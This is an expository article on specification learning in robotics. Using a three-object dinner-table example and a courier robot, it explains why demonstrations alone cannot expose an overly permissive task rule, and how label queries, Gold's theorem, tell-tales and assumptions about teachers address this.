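# Why a learner must ask about behaviour that might be unacceptable to find out what a person wants

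## What do a demonstration and a label each say about a task?

Specification learning is a field of machine learning and robotics in which a program infers, from what a person does or approves, which ways of carrying out a task that person would accept. Researchers use this evidence because most people who can set a dinner table cannot express what they know in a formal language that a robot can plan with. In learning from demonstration, the person performs the task while the learner watches. Alternatively, the learner can perform some version of the task and ask the person whether it was acceptable. This is called active learning when the learner decides what to ask about.

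Watching alone leaves doubts, even about simple tasks. As Shah, Li and Shah (2019) point out in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, a learner that has only seen its teacher put out the dishes before the cutlery cannot tell whether that order is a coincidence or a social convention. Shah and Shah (2018), in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, imagine someone who has shown a new household robot a couple of times how to lay the table, and ask whether that person could be confident that the robot would not put the saucer on top of the cup. A well-chosen question could settle either doubt. A table with three objects is enough to define the terms needed to compare what questions and demonstrations can settle.

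### Three objects, sixteen behaviours

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses this example to explain a method, which it then tests in simulation and with people teaching a real robot. A robot can reach a fork, a bowl and a plate. At each step it chooses one and places it on the table.

A *behaviour* is one complete execution of the task, here the ordered list of objects that the robot places, such as "plate, then bowl" or "bowl only". The formal literature calls this a trace. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence in which each position records the basic statements that are true at that point. Here there are three such statements, Fork, Bowl and Plate, each true once that object is in its place. "Plate, then bowl" is then the sequence {Plate}, {Plate,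 Bowl}. If the robot never picks up an object it has placed (a rule that Shah and colleagues gave the participants in their study), there are only sixteen behaviours, including the one in which it places nothing.

A person may accept placing the plate before the bowl but reject the reverse order, even though both leave the table in the same state. "Non-Markov" in the paper's title means that the person's verdict depends on the history of the execution, not only on the final state of the table.

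A *task specification* is a rule that divides all possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. There are 65,536 ways to divide just sixteen behaviours, and real tasks allow far more, so a learner considers a limited set of candidate rules, called *hypotheses*. Shah and colleagues' learner considers only rules with three kinds of parts: conditions that must hold throughout, events that must eventually happen, and constraints on order.

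### The two specifications

There are two hypotheses about the task. Under specification A, the robot must never place the fork, must eventually place the bowl, and must not place the bowl before the plate. Specification B includes only the first two conditions.

Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, is a formal language for rules of this kind, about order and time. It takes plain statements such as Bowl, joins them with ordinary logical words (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and"), and adds operators that refer to moments in the execution. A and B need three of these operators:

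- G p, read "globally p", is true if p holds at every moment from now to the end.
- F p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

The two specifications then look like this:

A = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate)

B = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl

The last part of A, "no bowl until the plate", is true only if the plate arrives at some point, so A makes the plate compulsory even though no part of the formula has the form "eventually Plate". Adding F Plate to A would change the text but not the verdict on any behaviour. Roy and Huang call two such formulas equivalent. No question about a behaviour could separate them, and a learner doesn't need to tell them apart, because a robot that follows either one does equally well. A learner achieves *identification* when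 it settles on a hypothesis that accepts exactly the behaviours that the true specification accepts, even if the two formulas are written differently.

(Shah and colleagues word "until" a little differently: in their version q must come strictly later than now, and p must still hold at that moment. For a robot that starts with an empty table and places one object at a time, both versions give the same verdicts.)

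With so few behaviours it is possible to check every one.

| Behaviour | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| plate, then bowl | accepts | accepts |
| bowl only | rejects | accepts |
| bowl, then plate | rejects | accepts |
| plate only | rejects | rejects |
| nothing placed | rejects | rejects |
| any of the eleven behaviours that include the fork | rejects | rejects |

A accepts one behaviour and B accepts three, including the one that A accepts. Logicians say that A implies B, because any behaviour that satisfies A also satisfies B. One sentence in the 2020 paper reverses the implication, but the formulas make the direction clear, and the paper later describes A as the more restrictive of the two. The pattern isn't specific to crockery, since Shah and colleagues used the same pair of formulas in their 2019 planning paper for a task with two waypoints to visit and a threat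 to avoid.

What the teacher wants determines whether a hypothesis is wrong, and in which direction. If the teacher wants A and the learner believes B, the hypothesis is *too permissive*, because it accepts "bowl only", which the true specification rejects. If the teacher wants B and the learner believes A, the hypothesis is *too strict*, because it rejects "bowl only", which the teacher would have accepted. A single hypothesis can also be wrong in both directions. If the teacher wants B but the learner believes the robot must never place the fork and must eventually place the plate, the learner would wrongly accept "plate only" and reject "bowl only".

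### What each kind of evidence rules out

A *demonstration* is a behaviour that the teacher chooses and performs, and that the learner assumes is acceptable. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that the teacher never misjudges the robot's own executions. In a *label query*, the learner presents a behaviour and the teacher says whether it is acceptable. The literature calls this a membership query, because the learner asks whether the behaviour belongs to the set of acceptable ones. Angluin (1988) studied it along with several other types of query in *Queries and Concept Learning*. One of these, the equivalence query, asks the teacher whether a whole hypothesis is correct ("is B exactly your rule?"). Roy and Huang avoid equivalence queries on the ground that a non-expert can't be expected to judge whether a formula captures precisely what they intend.

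The learner keeps a *version space*, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label and demonstration so far. A hypothesis is consistent if it accepts every behaviour that the teacher performed or called acceptable and rejects every behaviour that the teacher called unacceptable.

Suppose the version space starts with A and B, and the teacher demonstrates "plate, then bowl". Both specifications accept it, so both stay, however many times the teacher repeats it. The demonstration would have removed any hypothesis that required the fork, banned the plate, or required the bowl to be placed first.

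Now the learner places the bowl, leaves the plate and the fork where they are, and asks whether this is acceptable. A rejects "bowl only" and B accepts it, so the answer "acceptable" refutes A and the answer "unacceptable" refutes B. The learner doesn't need to know beforehand which answer it will get, because either one removes a candidate. Roy and Huang rely throughout on the fact that when two formulas disagree about a trace, a label on that trace is inconsistent with one of them.

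Shah and colleagues choose "bowl only" as their example of an informative query for the same reason, though their learner uses probabilities. In the example, it starts with a belief of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B. A label that contradicts a formula gives that formula a very small likelihood rather than ruling it out, so the belief shifts heavily towards the other one. Shah and colleagues also explain why the answer matters even to a learner that already sets the table acceptably. A cautious robot that is unsure between A and B will always place the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both. If the teacher wanted B, this is acceptable, but the robot loses flexibility by always placing a plate that nobody asked for.

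### Who chooses, what the answer is, and what it refutes

The differences between demonstrations and queries, between "yes" and "no" answers, and between confirmation and refutation are three separate distinctions, though they are easy to conflate.

One difference between a demonstration and a label is who chooses the behaviour. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, a 2021 paper on teaching concepts to robots, the robot produces the situation for a label query, while the human selects it for a demonstration. For some concepts, a robot that makes up situations at random would rarely produce a positive one. In the table, for example, only one behaviour in sixteen is acceptable if the teacher wants A, but a teacher finds it at once. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also lists "demonstration queries", in which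 the robot asks for a demonstration but the teacher still decides what to perform. The survey's remaining type, besides label queries, is the feature query, which asks directly about a property of the task. "Does the plate have to come first?" would separate A from B without anyone performing the task, provided the learner already knows that this property is in doubt.

A demonstration always shows that a behaviour is acceptable, assuming teachers demonstrate only what they accept. When the learner asks for a label instead, the teacher can answer that the behaviour is acceptable or that it is not.

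Evidence can refute the learner's hypothesis only if the answer can differ from the one the hypothesis predicts, and neither fact determines whether it can. The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) explain this in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, using a puzzle by Peter Wason. An experimenter has a rule for triples of numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The player proposes other triples and is told whether each one fits. Many players guess something like "numbers increasing by 2", when the real rule is just "increasing numbers". A player who tests this guess with 6, 8, 10 hears yes, and will hear yes to every other triple that increases by 2. A player who tries 2, 4, 7 also hears yes, but this answer refutes the guess, which predicted a no.

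Similarly, if the learner at the table holds A, the answer "acceptable" for "bowl only" refutes it, because A predicts that the teacher will call "bowl only" unacceptable. Here a demonstration could also refute A without a question, since a teacher who wants B might happen to demonstrate "bowl only".

A "no" can also leave every candidate in place. Suppose the learner places the fork and then the bowl, and the teacher calls that unacceptable. It is unacceptable under both specifications, so the version space does not change. Had the teacher said "acceptable", both would have been eliminated, and the empty version space would be a sign that the true specification was never among the candidates. This possibility is also why eliminating A does not by itself prove B. B is then the only candidate left, but the teacher's rule may have been neither A nor B. Klayman and Ha make the general point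 that single cases can conclusively falsify a rule but never verify it.

A label query is a *falsifying query* when the learner's current hypothesis disagrees about the behaviour with another hypothesis still in the version space, so that one of the two answers would refute the current hypothesis. "Bowl only" is a falsifying query whether the learner holds A or B. If the learner holds A but the teacher wants B, the learner needs to hear "acceptable", and the teacher may supply that evidence without being asked. If the learner holds B but the teacher wants A, the learner needs to hear "unacceptable" about either "bowl only" or "bowl, then plate", and this teacher has no reason to demonstrate either behaviour.

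## Why can acceptable examples not expose a specification that is too permissive?

A learner that holds B will never discover by watching that the teacher wants A, the stricter rule. The argument has two premises, and it applies to any hypothesis that is too permissive:

1. The hypothesis contains the true specification. It accepts every behaviour that the true specification accepts, and at least one more.
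2. Every demonstration lies inside the true specification, because the teacher performs only acceptable behaviours.

The hypothesis therefore accepts every demonstration. Only a demonstration that the hypothesis rejects could refute it, and this teacher will never give one. This holds however many demonstrations there are, however varied they are and however skilled the teacher is. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of forty years of learning theory, states that a learner that sees only positive examples cannot detect an overgeneralized hypothesis.

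Linguists call the same difficulty the Logical Problem of Language Acquisition. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child learning English who begins to accept all English sentences plus some that start with the verb, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Every correct sentence the child hears fits this larger language. Children still end up speaking English, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over what prevents the error.

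A specification that is too strict is easier to expose, as "bowl only" showed with A, but the demonstrations have to vary. If a teacher wants B but always puts the plate down first, more demonstrations will not rule out A.

Some hypotheses are too strict in some ways and too permissive in others, and a demonstration can then mislead the learner. Suppose the teacher wants B, but the learner believes that the plate is compulsory and the bowl optional. Demonstrating "bowl only" refutes this hypothesis, but shows only that it is too strict. The learner still has no reason to doubt "plate only". If it now requires either the bowl or the plate, its new hypothesis allows everything B allows, so no further demonstration can refute it.

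### The two boundaries of the version space

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who introduced version spaces, described them by two boundaries. The most specific boundary consists of the remaining hypotheses that contain no other remaining hypothesis, and the most general boundary consists of those that no other remaining hypothesis contains. When only A and B are left, A forms the most specific boundary and B forms the most general one.

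An acceptable example that refutes the strictest hypothesis moves the specific boundary outwards to a more permissive one. An unacceptable example that refutes the most permissive hypothesis moves the general boundary inwards to a stricter one. When the two boundaries meet, one hypothesis is left and the learner has finished.

Acceptable examples can remove a hypothesis from the general boundary, but they can never replace it with a stricter one. A stricter hypothesis accepts only some of the same behaviours, so any example that rules out the original rules out the stricter one too. If a hypothesis accepts everything the true specification accepts, acceptable examples can't even remove it. They can therefore make the boundaries meet on their own only if the true specification was one of the most general candidates to begin with.

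### A courier robot and its stops

One natural response is for the learner to always hold the strictest hypothesis that fits the examples. It will then err only by being too strict, which demonstrations can correct. Lange and colleagues call this the subset principle and remark that it is easier said than done.

Learning from acceptable examples works well in simple cases. For example, a courier robot has to deliver a parcel and may make other stops first. Only the number of stops matters, so there is one behaviour for each whole number. The teacher accepts at most k stops, for some whole number k. The learner guesses that the limit is the largest number of stops it has seen. If the limit is 5, it may guess 3 for a while, but once the teacher demonstrates five stops, it guesses 5 and never changes its guess again.

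Suppose we add one more candidate, "no limit", under which any number of stops is acceptable. If this is what the teacher wants, the learner's guess keeps rising forever. A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 shows that no learner, however clever, can settle on the right candidate in every case from acceptable examples alone.

Gold imagined an infinite sequence of demonstrations that includes every acceptable behaviour at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. The learner guesses the specification after each demonstration. It *identifies a specification in the limit* if, on every such sequence, it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. The learner need not know when this has happened. A set of candidate specifications is identifiable if a single learner can identify every specification in the set.

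The stops do not form an identifiable set. The following outline adapts the proof that Johnson gives for any growing chain of specifications together with their union. Take any learner, and suppose that it can identify every finite limit. A teacher can then defeat it as follows:

1. Demonstrate "no stops" again and again until the learner guesses limit 0. It must do so eventually, because "no stops" is the only behaviour that limit 0 accepts, and so the sequence is complete.
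2. Alternate between no stops and one stop until the learner guesses limit 1. Again it must, because everything so far is acceptable under limit 1.
3. Add two stops and cycle through all three behaviours until the learner guesses limit 2. Continue in this way, adding one stop each time.

The finished sequence includes every number of stops, so it is a complete sequence for "no limit". But along the way the learner guesses limit 0, limit 1, limit 2 and so on without end, so it never settles on "no limit". Therefore no learner can identify both "no limit" and every finite limit.

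The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works. A learner that infers from a demonstration of 1,000 stops that there is no limit will be wrong when the limit is exactly 1,000. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that a child could treat silence as evidence by predicting which sentences it will hear and counting a failed prediction against its current rule. Johnson replies that such a learner still turns a list of examples into a guess, so the theorem covers it. However long the learner waits for six stops, there is a permissible sequence in which they come later. Probabilistic learners avoid this problem only by assuming something about how the teacher picks the demonstrations.

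Johnson also corrects several misreadings of the theorem. It concerns sets of candidates, and any single specification can be learned, since a learner that always guesses "no limit" identifies "no limit" perfectly. The difficulty comes from how the candidates nest inside each other, not from how complicated the individual rules are. If no two candidates share a behaviour, one demonstration identifies the right one, even from an infinite set.

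Gold's original version covers any set of languages that includes every finite language and at least one infinite one, where a language is a set of strings. It also applies to linear temporal logic if the logic has an operator for "at the next moment". For any finite list of finite traces, there is then a formula that accepts exactly those traces, while other formulas accept infinitely many, so no learner can identify every such formula from demonstrations alone.

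It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Gold required success on every possible sequence of examples, however perverse, and set no deadline. Johnson argues that this makes the theorem a poor model of how children learn. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but causes no trouble for actual calculators. A similar objection could apply to household robots, since people who show a robot how to deliver parcels do not plan each demonstration around its latest guess. The containment argument still holds, whether the teacher is helpful or hostile, but it shows only that demonstrations cannot refute a hypothesis that is too permissive. It does not settle whether a learner could avoid adopting one.

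### When acceptable examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can succeed. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates it for any countable set of candidates, meaning any set that can be written as a numbered list. Each candidate specification S must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of behaviours that S accepts and that no strictly narrower candidate accepts in full. Once the demonstrations include the whole tell-tale, the learner can guess S without the risk that a strictly narrower candidate is the true one.

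For limit 5, the single behaviour "five stops" is a tell-tale, because every narrower limit rejects it. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of demonstrations has a largest number of stops, m, and limit m accepts all of them while being narrower than "no limit". So the candidates are identifiable if they are all finite limits, but not if they also include "no limit".

Lange and colleagues explain why the condition is necessary. If a learner identifies S, some finite run of demonstrations must lead it to guess S and keep that guess whatever further behaviour acceptable under S it sees. Otherwise a teacher could keep it changing its guess forever. If a narrower candidate also accepted every behaviour in that run, a teacher who wanted the narrower candidate could start with the same run, and the learner would settle on S and stay wrong. So no narrower candidate can accept all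 the behaviours in the run, which makes them a tell-tale.

The condition is also sufficient, because the learner can go through its numbered list of candidates and guess the first one that accepts every demonstration so far and whose tell-tale has appeared among them.

A computer program must also be able to compute the tell-tales, which complicates the subset principle. Lange and colleagues describe a set of candidates that a program can identify only if it sometimes abandons a guess that no demonstration has contradicted. In their example, whether a narrower rival exists depends on whether some other program ever halts, and no general procedure can determine that in advance. The learner must therefore sometimes adopt a hypothesis that is too permissive and withdraw it later, when its own calculations reveal a narrower rival.

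Acceptable examples can even identify a prohibition. Suppose a learner knows that the robot may make any number of stops except one particular number, but not which number is prohibited. It can guess the smallest number it has not yet seen. Eventually every smaller number will have appeared, and the guess will be right from then on. The containment argument does not apply here because no candidate contains another. But if "no limit" is also a candidate, the set of candidates is no longer identifiable, because any finite set of demonstrations fits both "no limit" and infinitely many narrower candidates. One mistake by the teacher has the same effect. Li and colleagues point out that, for sets of this kind, a sequence with one wrong example can include every behaviour and so fit every candidate equally well.

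The dinner table also meets Angluin's condition. Sixteen behaviours allow finitely many specifications, so each specification has finitely many narrower rivals. A tell-tale can be formed by taking, for each rival, one behaviour that the specification accepts and the rival does not. If A and B are the only candidates, "bowl only" is a tell-tale for B. The learner can start with A and switch to B if "bowl only" appears.

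In a finite task, demonstrations alone can lead a cautious learner to the right specification, so it is not strictly true that a learner must ask. But this is guaranteed only if, as Gold assumes, the teacher eventually demonstrates everything acceptable. Someone who would accept the bowl alone but likes the look of a plate may never lay the table without a plate. However many plate-then-bowl dinners the learner sees, it cannot tell whether it has seen all the acceptable behaviours.

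### What labels add

In the example of the courier whose true limit is 5, "no limit" is now back on the list, but the learner can ask whether a given number of stops is acceptable. It doubles the number until the answer is "unacceptable", then narrows the gap between the highest number it knows is acceptable and the lowest it knows is unacceptable.

| Stops in the question | Teacher's answer | Candidates left |
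|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | limit 1 or higher, or no limit |
| 2 | acceptable | limit 2 or higher, or no limit |
| 4 | acceptable | limit 4 or higher, or no limit |
| 8 | unacceptable | limits 4, 5, 6 and 7 |
| 6 | unacceptable | limits 4 and 5 |
| 5 | acceptable | limit 5 |

The fourth answer rules out "no limit" and every limit from 8 upwards, which no demonstration could do, so the general boundary drops to limit 7. After the sixth answer, the learner has the right hypothesis and knows it is right, provided that the teacher's rule was on the list and the labels are correct.

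If the teacher has no limit, every answer is "acceptable". A learner that guesses "no limit" until it hears otherwise is right from the start and never changes its guess, so it meets Gold's definition. But it can never be certain, because even after it hears that a million stops is "acceptable", a limit of two million would still fit every answer so far.

Asking a fixed number of questions would not let the learner escape Gold's theorem. If the teacher answers "acceptable" each time, the remaining candidates are "no limit" and every finite limit at or above the largest number the learner asked about. These candidates form the same kind of chain as before, so the teacher can restart the defeating sequence from there.

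A learner that can ask any number of questions can overcome this obstacle for every countable set of candidates. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that "any countable collection C can be non-uniformly identified with feedback". At each step, the teacher gives one example from the true specification, the learner makes a label query, which asks whether one behaviour of its choice is acceptable, and the learner then names a candidate from the numbered list. "Non-uniformly" means that the time the learner needs may depend on which specification is true, but not on the order of the teacher's examples.

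The learner in the proof numbers the behaviours and asks about them in order, starting from 0. After each answer, it guesses the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the evidence. Suppose the true specification first appears at position k. Each of the k candidates before it disagrees with it about at least one behaviour. The learner reaches that behaviour after finitely many questions, and the answer rules out the candidate. Once the learner has ruled out all k earlier candidates and reached at least step k, it guesses the true specification and keeps that guess, because correct answers can't rule it out.

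With the courier, the list could begin with "no limit", followed by limit 0, limit 1 and so on. If the true limit is 5, the answers about one to five stops eliminate limits 0 to 4, and the answer about six stops eliminates "no limit". From that point on the guess is limit 5. (Bai and colleagues assume that every specification accepts infinitely many behaviours, which a limit of five stops does not. The proof carries over if the teacher may repeat examples.)

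In theory, a learner can test for permissive errors more directly with a *subset query*, which Angluin defined in her 1988 paper. The learner asks whether every behaviour that its hypothesis accepts is acceptable, and if the answer is no, the teacher also supplies a behaviour that the hypothesis wrongly accepts. A single query would therefore expose a hypothesis that is too permissive. But the teacher would have to judge an entire rule, which is the difficulty that led Roy and Huang to avoid equivalence queries.

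### Does the learner have to ask?

The learner that Bai and colleagues describe asks about behaviours in numerical order, whatever it believes, rather than choosing questions to find a particular error. It can discover that its specification is too permissive because it learns that some behaviours are unacceptable, and a teacher can provide this information without being asked.

Gold had already proved this in 1967. As Li and colleagues restate his result, a learner can identify every countable set of candidates if it receives a sequence that covers every behaviour and labels each one correctly. Gold considered three ways of supplying the labels, including at the learner's request. Johnson notes that if a learner can identify a set of candidates with labels supplied in one of these ways, some learner can do so with either of the others. Asking for labels therefore does not enlarge the range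 of specifications that a learner can eventually identify from them.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows the same pattern in language models. It considers a model that should eventually be able to produce all the valid strings it has not seen, and no invalid ones. For a large class of models and most collections of candidate languages, the paper proves that valid examples alone do not make this possible. Adding invalid examples makes it possible for every countable collection. The model is given these examples and does not ask for them.

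Unacceptable examples must be labelled as unacceptable. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of behaviours, one acceptable and one unacceptable, without being told which is which. For specifications that accept infinitely many behaviours, this learner can identify strictly fewer sets of candidates than one that sees only acceptable examples. For instance, if two specifications have no behaviour in common, a teacher can pair each behaviour from one with a behaviour from the other, and the same sequence of pairs will fit both.

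So the theory supports the claim that the learner needs certain information, but not that it must ask for it. To refute a hypothesis that contains the true specification, the learner must be told that some behaviour the hypothesis accepts is unacceptable. If a teacher happens to remark that six stops would be too many, the courier can reject "no limit" without having asked.

Choosing the questions matters for a different reason, which is that it saves time. If the courier's true limit is 1,000, a learner that asks about 0, 1, 2 and so on in order needs 1,002 questions to be sure. A learner that doubles the number until it is rejected, then repeatedly halves the gap between the highest accepted number and the lowest rejected one, needs 20. At the dinner table, only two of the fifteen behaviours that A rejects would refute B. A teacher who volunteers one of the fifteen at random will probably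 name one that doesn't refute B, but a learner that compares A with B can find one that does before it asks anything.

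## When do demonstrations also show what is unacceptable?

The containment argument uses only the fact that demonstrations are acceptable and ignores how the teacher chose them. If someone lays the table fifty times and always includes a plate, most people would conclude that the plate is compulsory, and they would often be right. A learner can reach the same conclusion if it assumes something about how teachers choose, because the absence of a behaviour the teacher could have shown is then evidence that the behaviour is unacceptable. This is a serious objection to the claim that a learner has to ask.

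Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters. After each demonstration, the learner updates its odds:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(demonstration | A) / P(demonstration | B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the learner assumes only that demonstrations are acceptable, A and B give "plate, then bowl" the same likelihood, so the ratio is 1 and the learner's belief never changes. This is the containment argument in terms of probability. But if a teacher who wanted B would sometimes have done something else, the ratio is greater than 1, and every demonstration makes A more probable relative to B. The size of that change depends on what the learner assumes about the teacher.

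### A teacher who picks at random

Suppose the teacher picks each demonstration uniformly at random from the acceptable behaviours. If a hypothesis accepts k behaviours, each has probability 1/k, and n independent demonstrations that fit the hypothesis have probability (1/k)ⁿ. If two hypotheses fit the demonstrations, each demonstration therefore favours the one that accepts fewer behaviours. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) credits this *size principle* to the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.

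At the dinner table, A accepts one behaviour and B accepts three, so each demonstration of "plate, then bowl" triples the odds of A against B. For the courier, a limit of 5 stops allows six behaviours (zero to five stops) and a limit of 11 allows twelve, so each delivery with five stops or fewer doubles the odds of limit 5 against limit 11.

"No limit" needs a different treatment, because nobody can pick with equal chances from infinitely many behaviours. Suppose a courier without a limit makes no stops half the time, one stop a quarter of the time, two stops an eighth of the time, and so on. This courier makes more than five stops once in 64 deliveries on average. The chance that none of 300 deliveries has more than five stops is (63/64)³⁰⁰, or just under 1%, so a learner that sees this has good reason to doubt "no limit".

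In this way, random examples can overcome the obstacle in Gold's theorem. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify a class of probabilistic grammars from randomly drawn sentences alone. Angluin extended the result in 1988 to very broad families of languages, provided the learner can approximate the probabilities with which the examples appear. The sequences that make a learner fail in Gold's proof are still possible, but they have probability zero. Angluin also showed that if the learner can assume nothing about these probabilities, random examples give it no advantage over Gold's setting. For example, a courier without a limit might make more than five stops only once in a billion deliveries, so 300 short trips would be almost no evidence of a limit.

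In most real tasks it is hard to count the acceptable behaviours, and the true probabilities depend on the task and the person demonstrating it. Shah and colleagues therefore use a substitute that depends only on the formula. A formula made of N clauses joined by "and" has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. Treating these combinations as equally likely gives the following ratio for a demonstration that both hypotheses accept:

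P(demonstration | h₁) / P(demonstration | h₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

A has three clauses and B has two, so the ratio is 8/4 = 2, less than the 3 we get by counting behaviours.

Shah and colleagues compared clause counting with a rule that ignores strictness, using a simulated agent that had to visit four points in a fixed order and avoid threats. The rule that ignored strictness favoured simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied, while clause counting was better at recovering the complete specification. This test suited clause counting because the task required a strict order. In a harder test, the agent could visit five points in any order. After ten or more demonstrations, the model's most probable formula was still correct, presumably because a simulated agent has no habits and soon breaks any order that the task does not require.

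### A teacher who avoids unnecessary effort

A driver who takes a long detour around a field probably has a reason not to cross it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use this idea to learn where a robot must not go. Their method assumes that the learner knows what the teacher is trying to minimise, such as distance, and how the robot can move. It then works as follows:

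1. Calculate the cost of the demonstrated route.
2. Sample cheaper routes between the same start and goal that the robot could physically follow.
3. Treat each of these as unsafe, because the teacher would otherwise have taken a cheaper one.
4. Find a set of unsafe places that every cheaper route enters at least once and no demonstration enters.

The learner thus generates its own unacceptable examples. In a test on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle, each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there were about 33.6 million possible sets of unsafe cells. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration.

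| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and inferred unsafe routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the inferred routes had reduced the version space from 256 sets to 3, but they could not reduce it to 1. Two cells remained uncertain. None of the more efficient routes passed through only one of them, so the learner could not tell which was unsafe, or whether both were.

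Suppose the teacher setting the dinner table always places as few objects as possible. "Bowl only" takes one placement and "plate, then bowl" takes two, so a teacher who demonstrates the longer version must consider the shorter one unacceptable. A single demonstration therefore rules out B, whereas the size principle only makes B less likely.

However, the learner cannot use the same reasoning to rule out behaviours that take as much effort as the demonstration or more. "Bowl, then plate" also takes two placements, so the learner cannot tell whether the order matters. Adding a fork to the finished table takes a third placement, which this teacher would avoid even if forks were welcome. If one of the candidate rules allows the extra fork, the demonstration does not rule it out, and the learner may still adopt a rule that is too permissive. Chou and colleagues describe a similar limit for movement.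 If the demonstrator minimises distance, the learner cannot infer any prohibitions from a straight stretch of a route, because no shorter path was available.

The teacher doesn't have to be perfectly efficient, but inefficiency weakens the evidence. If a demonstration may be up to 10% longer than the shortest acceptable route, then a 110-metre demonstration shows only that routes shorter than 100 metres are unsafe. When Chou and colleagues collected demonstrations from people in a driving simulator, they treated routes that improved on the demonstration by more than 10% as certainly unsafe. They gave routes with smaller improvements a probability of being unsafe that depended on the size of the improvement. As they expected, the error was higher than in their other experiments.

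Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer version of the assumption. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, they model a teacher who follows the rules and tends to choose better routes without always choosing the best. For a system without random disturbances, the probability of an allowed route is

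P(route | prohibitions) = exp(reward of the route) / sum of exp(reward) over all allowed routes

A prohibition removes routes from the sum, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The effect is largest when the teacher would otherwise have taken the removed routes often. The learner starts with no prohibitions and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations. Any prohibition that no demonstration breaks will either increase this probability or leave it unchanged, so the designer must decide when the learner should stop.

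This approach treats departures from the unconstrained model's predictions as signs of a rule. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends it to continuous movement. But people also depart from the model's predictions for other reasons. A driver may keep away from the edge of a cliff out of caution, even if no rule forbids going near it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) addresses this by estimating the teacher's risk tolerance together with the constraints. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) lets the learner infer the costs and constraints jointly, though the designer still has to specify the general form of the cost function. If that form leaves out something the teacher cares about, the learner may mistake that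 preference for a rule.

### A surprising detour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, apply this kind of reasoning to rules that depend on what has already happened. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a recharging tile. It must avoid lava, and if it gets wet it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. During one demonstration, wind pushes the agent into water. It then detours to a drying tile, although a direct route to the recharging tile is available.

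The learner represents each candidate specification as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a behaviour step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. It measures how poorly a candidate explains the demonstration by its surprise:

surprise = −ln P(demonstration | an agent trying to satisfy the candidate)

A *maximum-entropy planner* computes the probability. It models an agent that favours actions likely to lead to success but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. If the candidate requires only avoiding lava and recharging, the detour is surprising, because such an agent had a good chance of taking the direct route. The learner therefore labels the direct route unacceptable, looks for a small automaton that agrees with the labels it has invented so far, and repeats. It prefers small automata that make the demonstrations unsurprising.

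According to the abstract, the method "efficiently identifies a task from only one or two expert demonstrations". In one experiment, the learner had prior knowledge of the lava and the recharger and was given a single incomplete demonstration. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it had no such knowledge but was given two complete demonstrations. Both times it learned that the agent must dry off before recharging, although it could have chosen many other automata.

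However, the most probable automata still differed from the true one, so the method did not strictly identify it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that many of the differences had no effect in this grid within the planner's limit of 15 steps. They call this a "fundamental limitation of demonstrations": if two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in the available surroundings, a learner needs strong prior beliefs or other information to tell them apart. For example, a robot cannot learn to avoid a kind of tile that never appears. The demonstrations revealed the drying rule only because the wind happened to push the agent into the water.

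### A teacher who wants to be understood

Some teachers choose demonstrations for what the learner will infer from them. Suppose the teacher knows that the learner is deciding between A and B. A teacher who wants B can demonstrate "bowl only", which is unacceptable under A. If the teacher demonstrates "plate, then bowl" instead, the learner can infer that the teacher wants A. One demonstration is again enough, and the learner doesn't need to know how much effort each behaviour takes. Chou and colleagues mention earlier research on human-robot communication in which a surprising demonstration prompts the observer to look for an unstated fact.

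This inference depends on the teacher knowing which alternatives the learner is considering. Someone who doesn't realise that a robot might think plates are compulsory has no reason to show it a table without plates. If the robot treats an ordinary dinner as a deliberate lesson, it will wrongly conclude that plates are compulsory.

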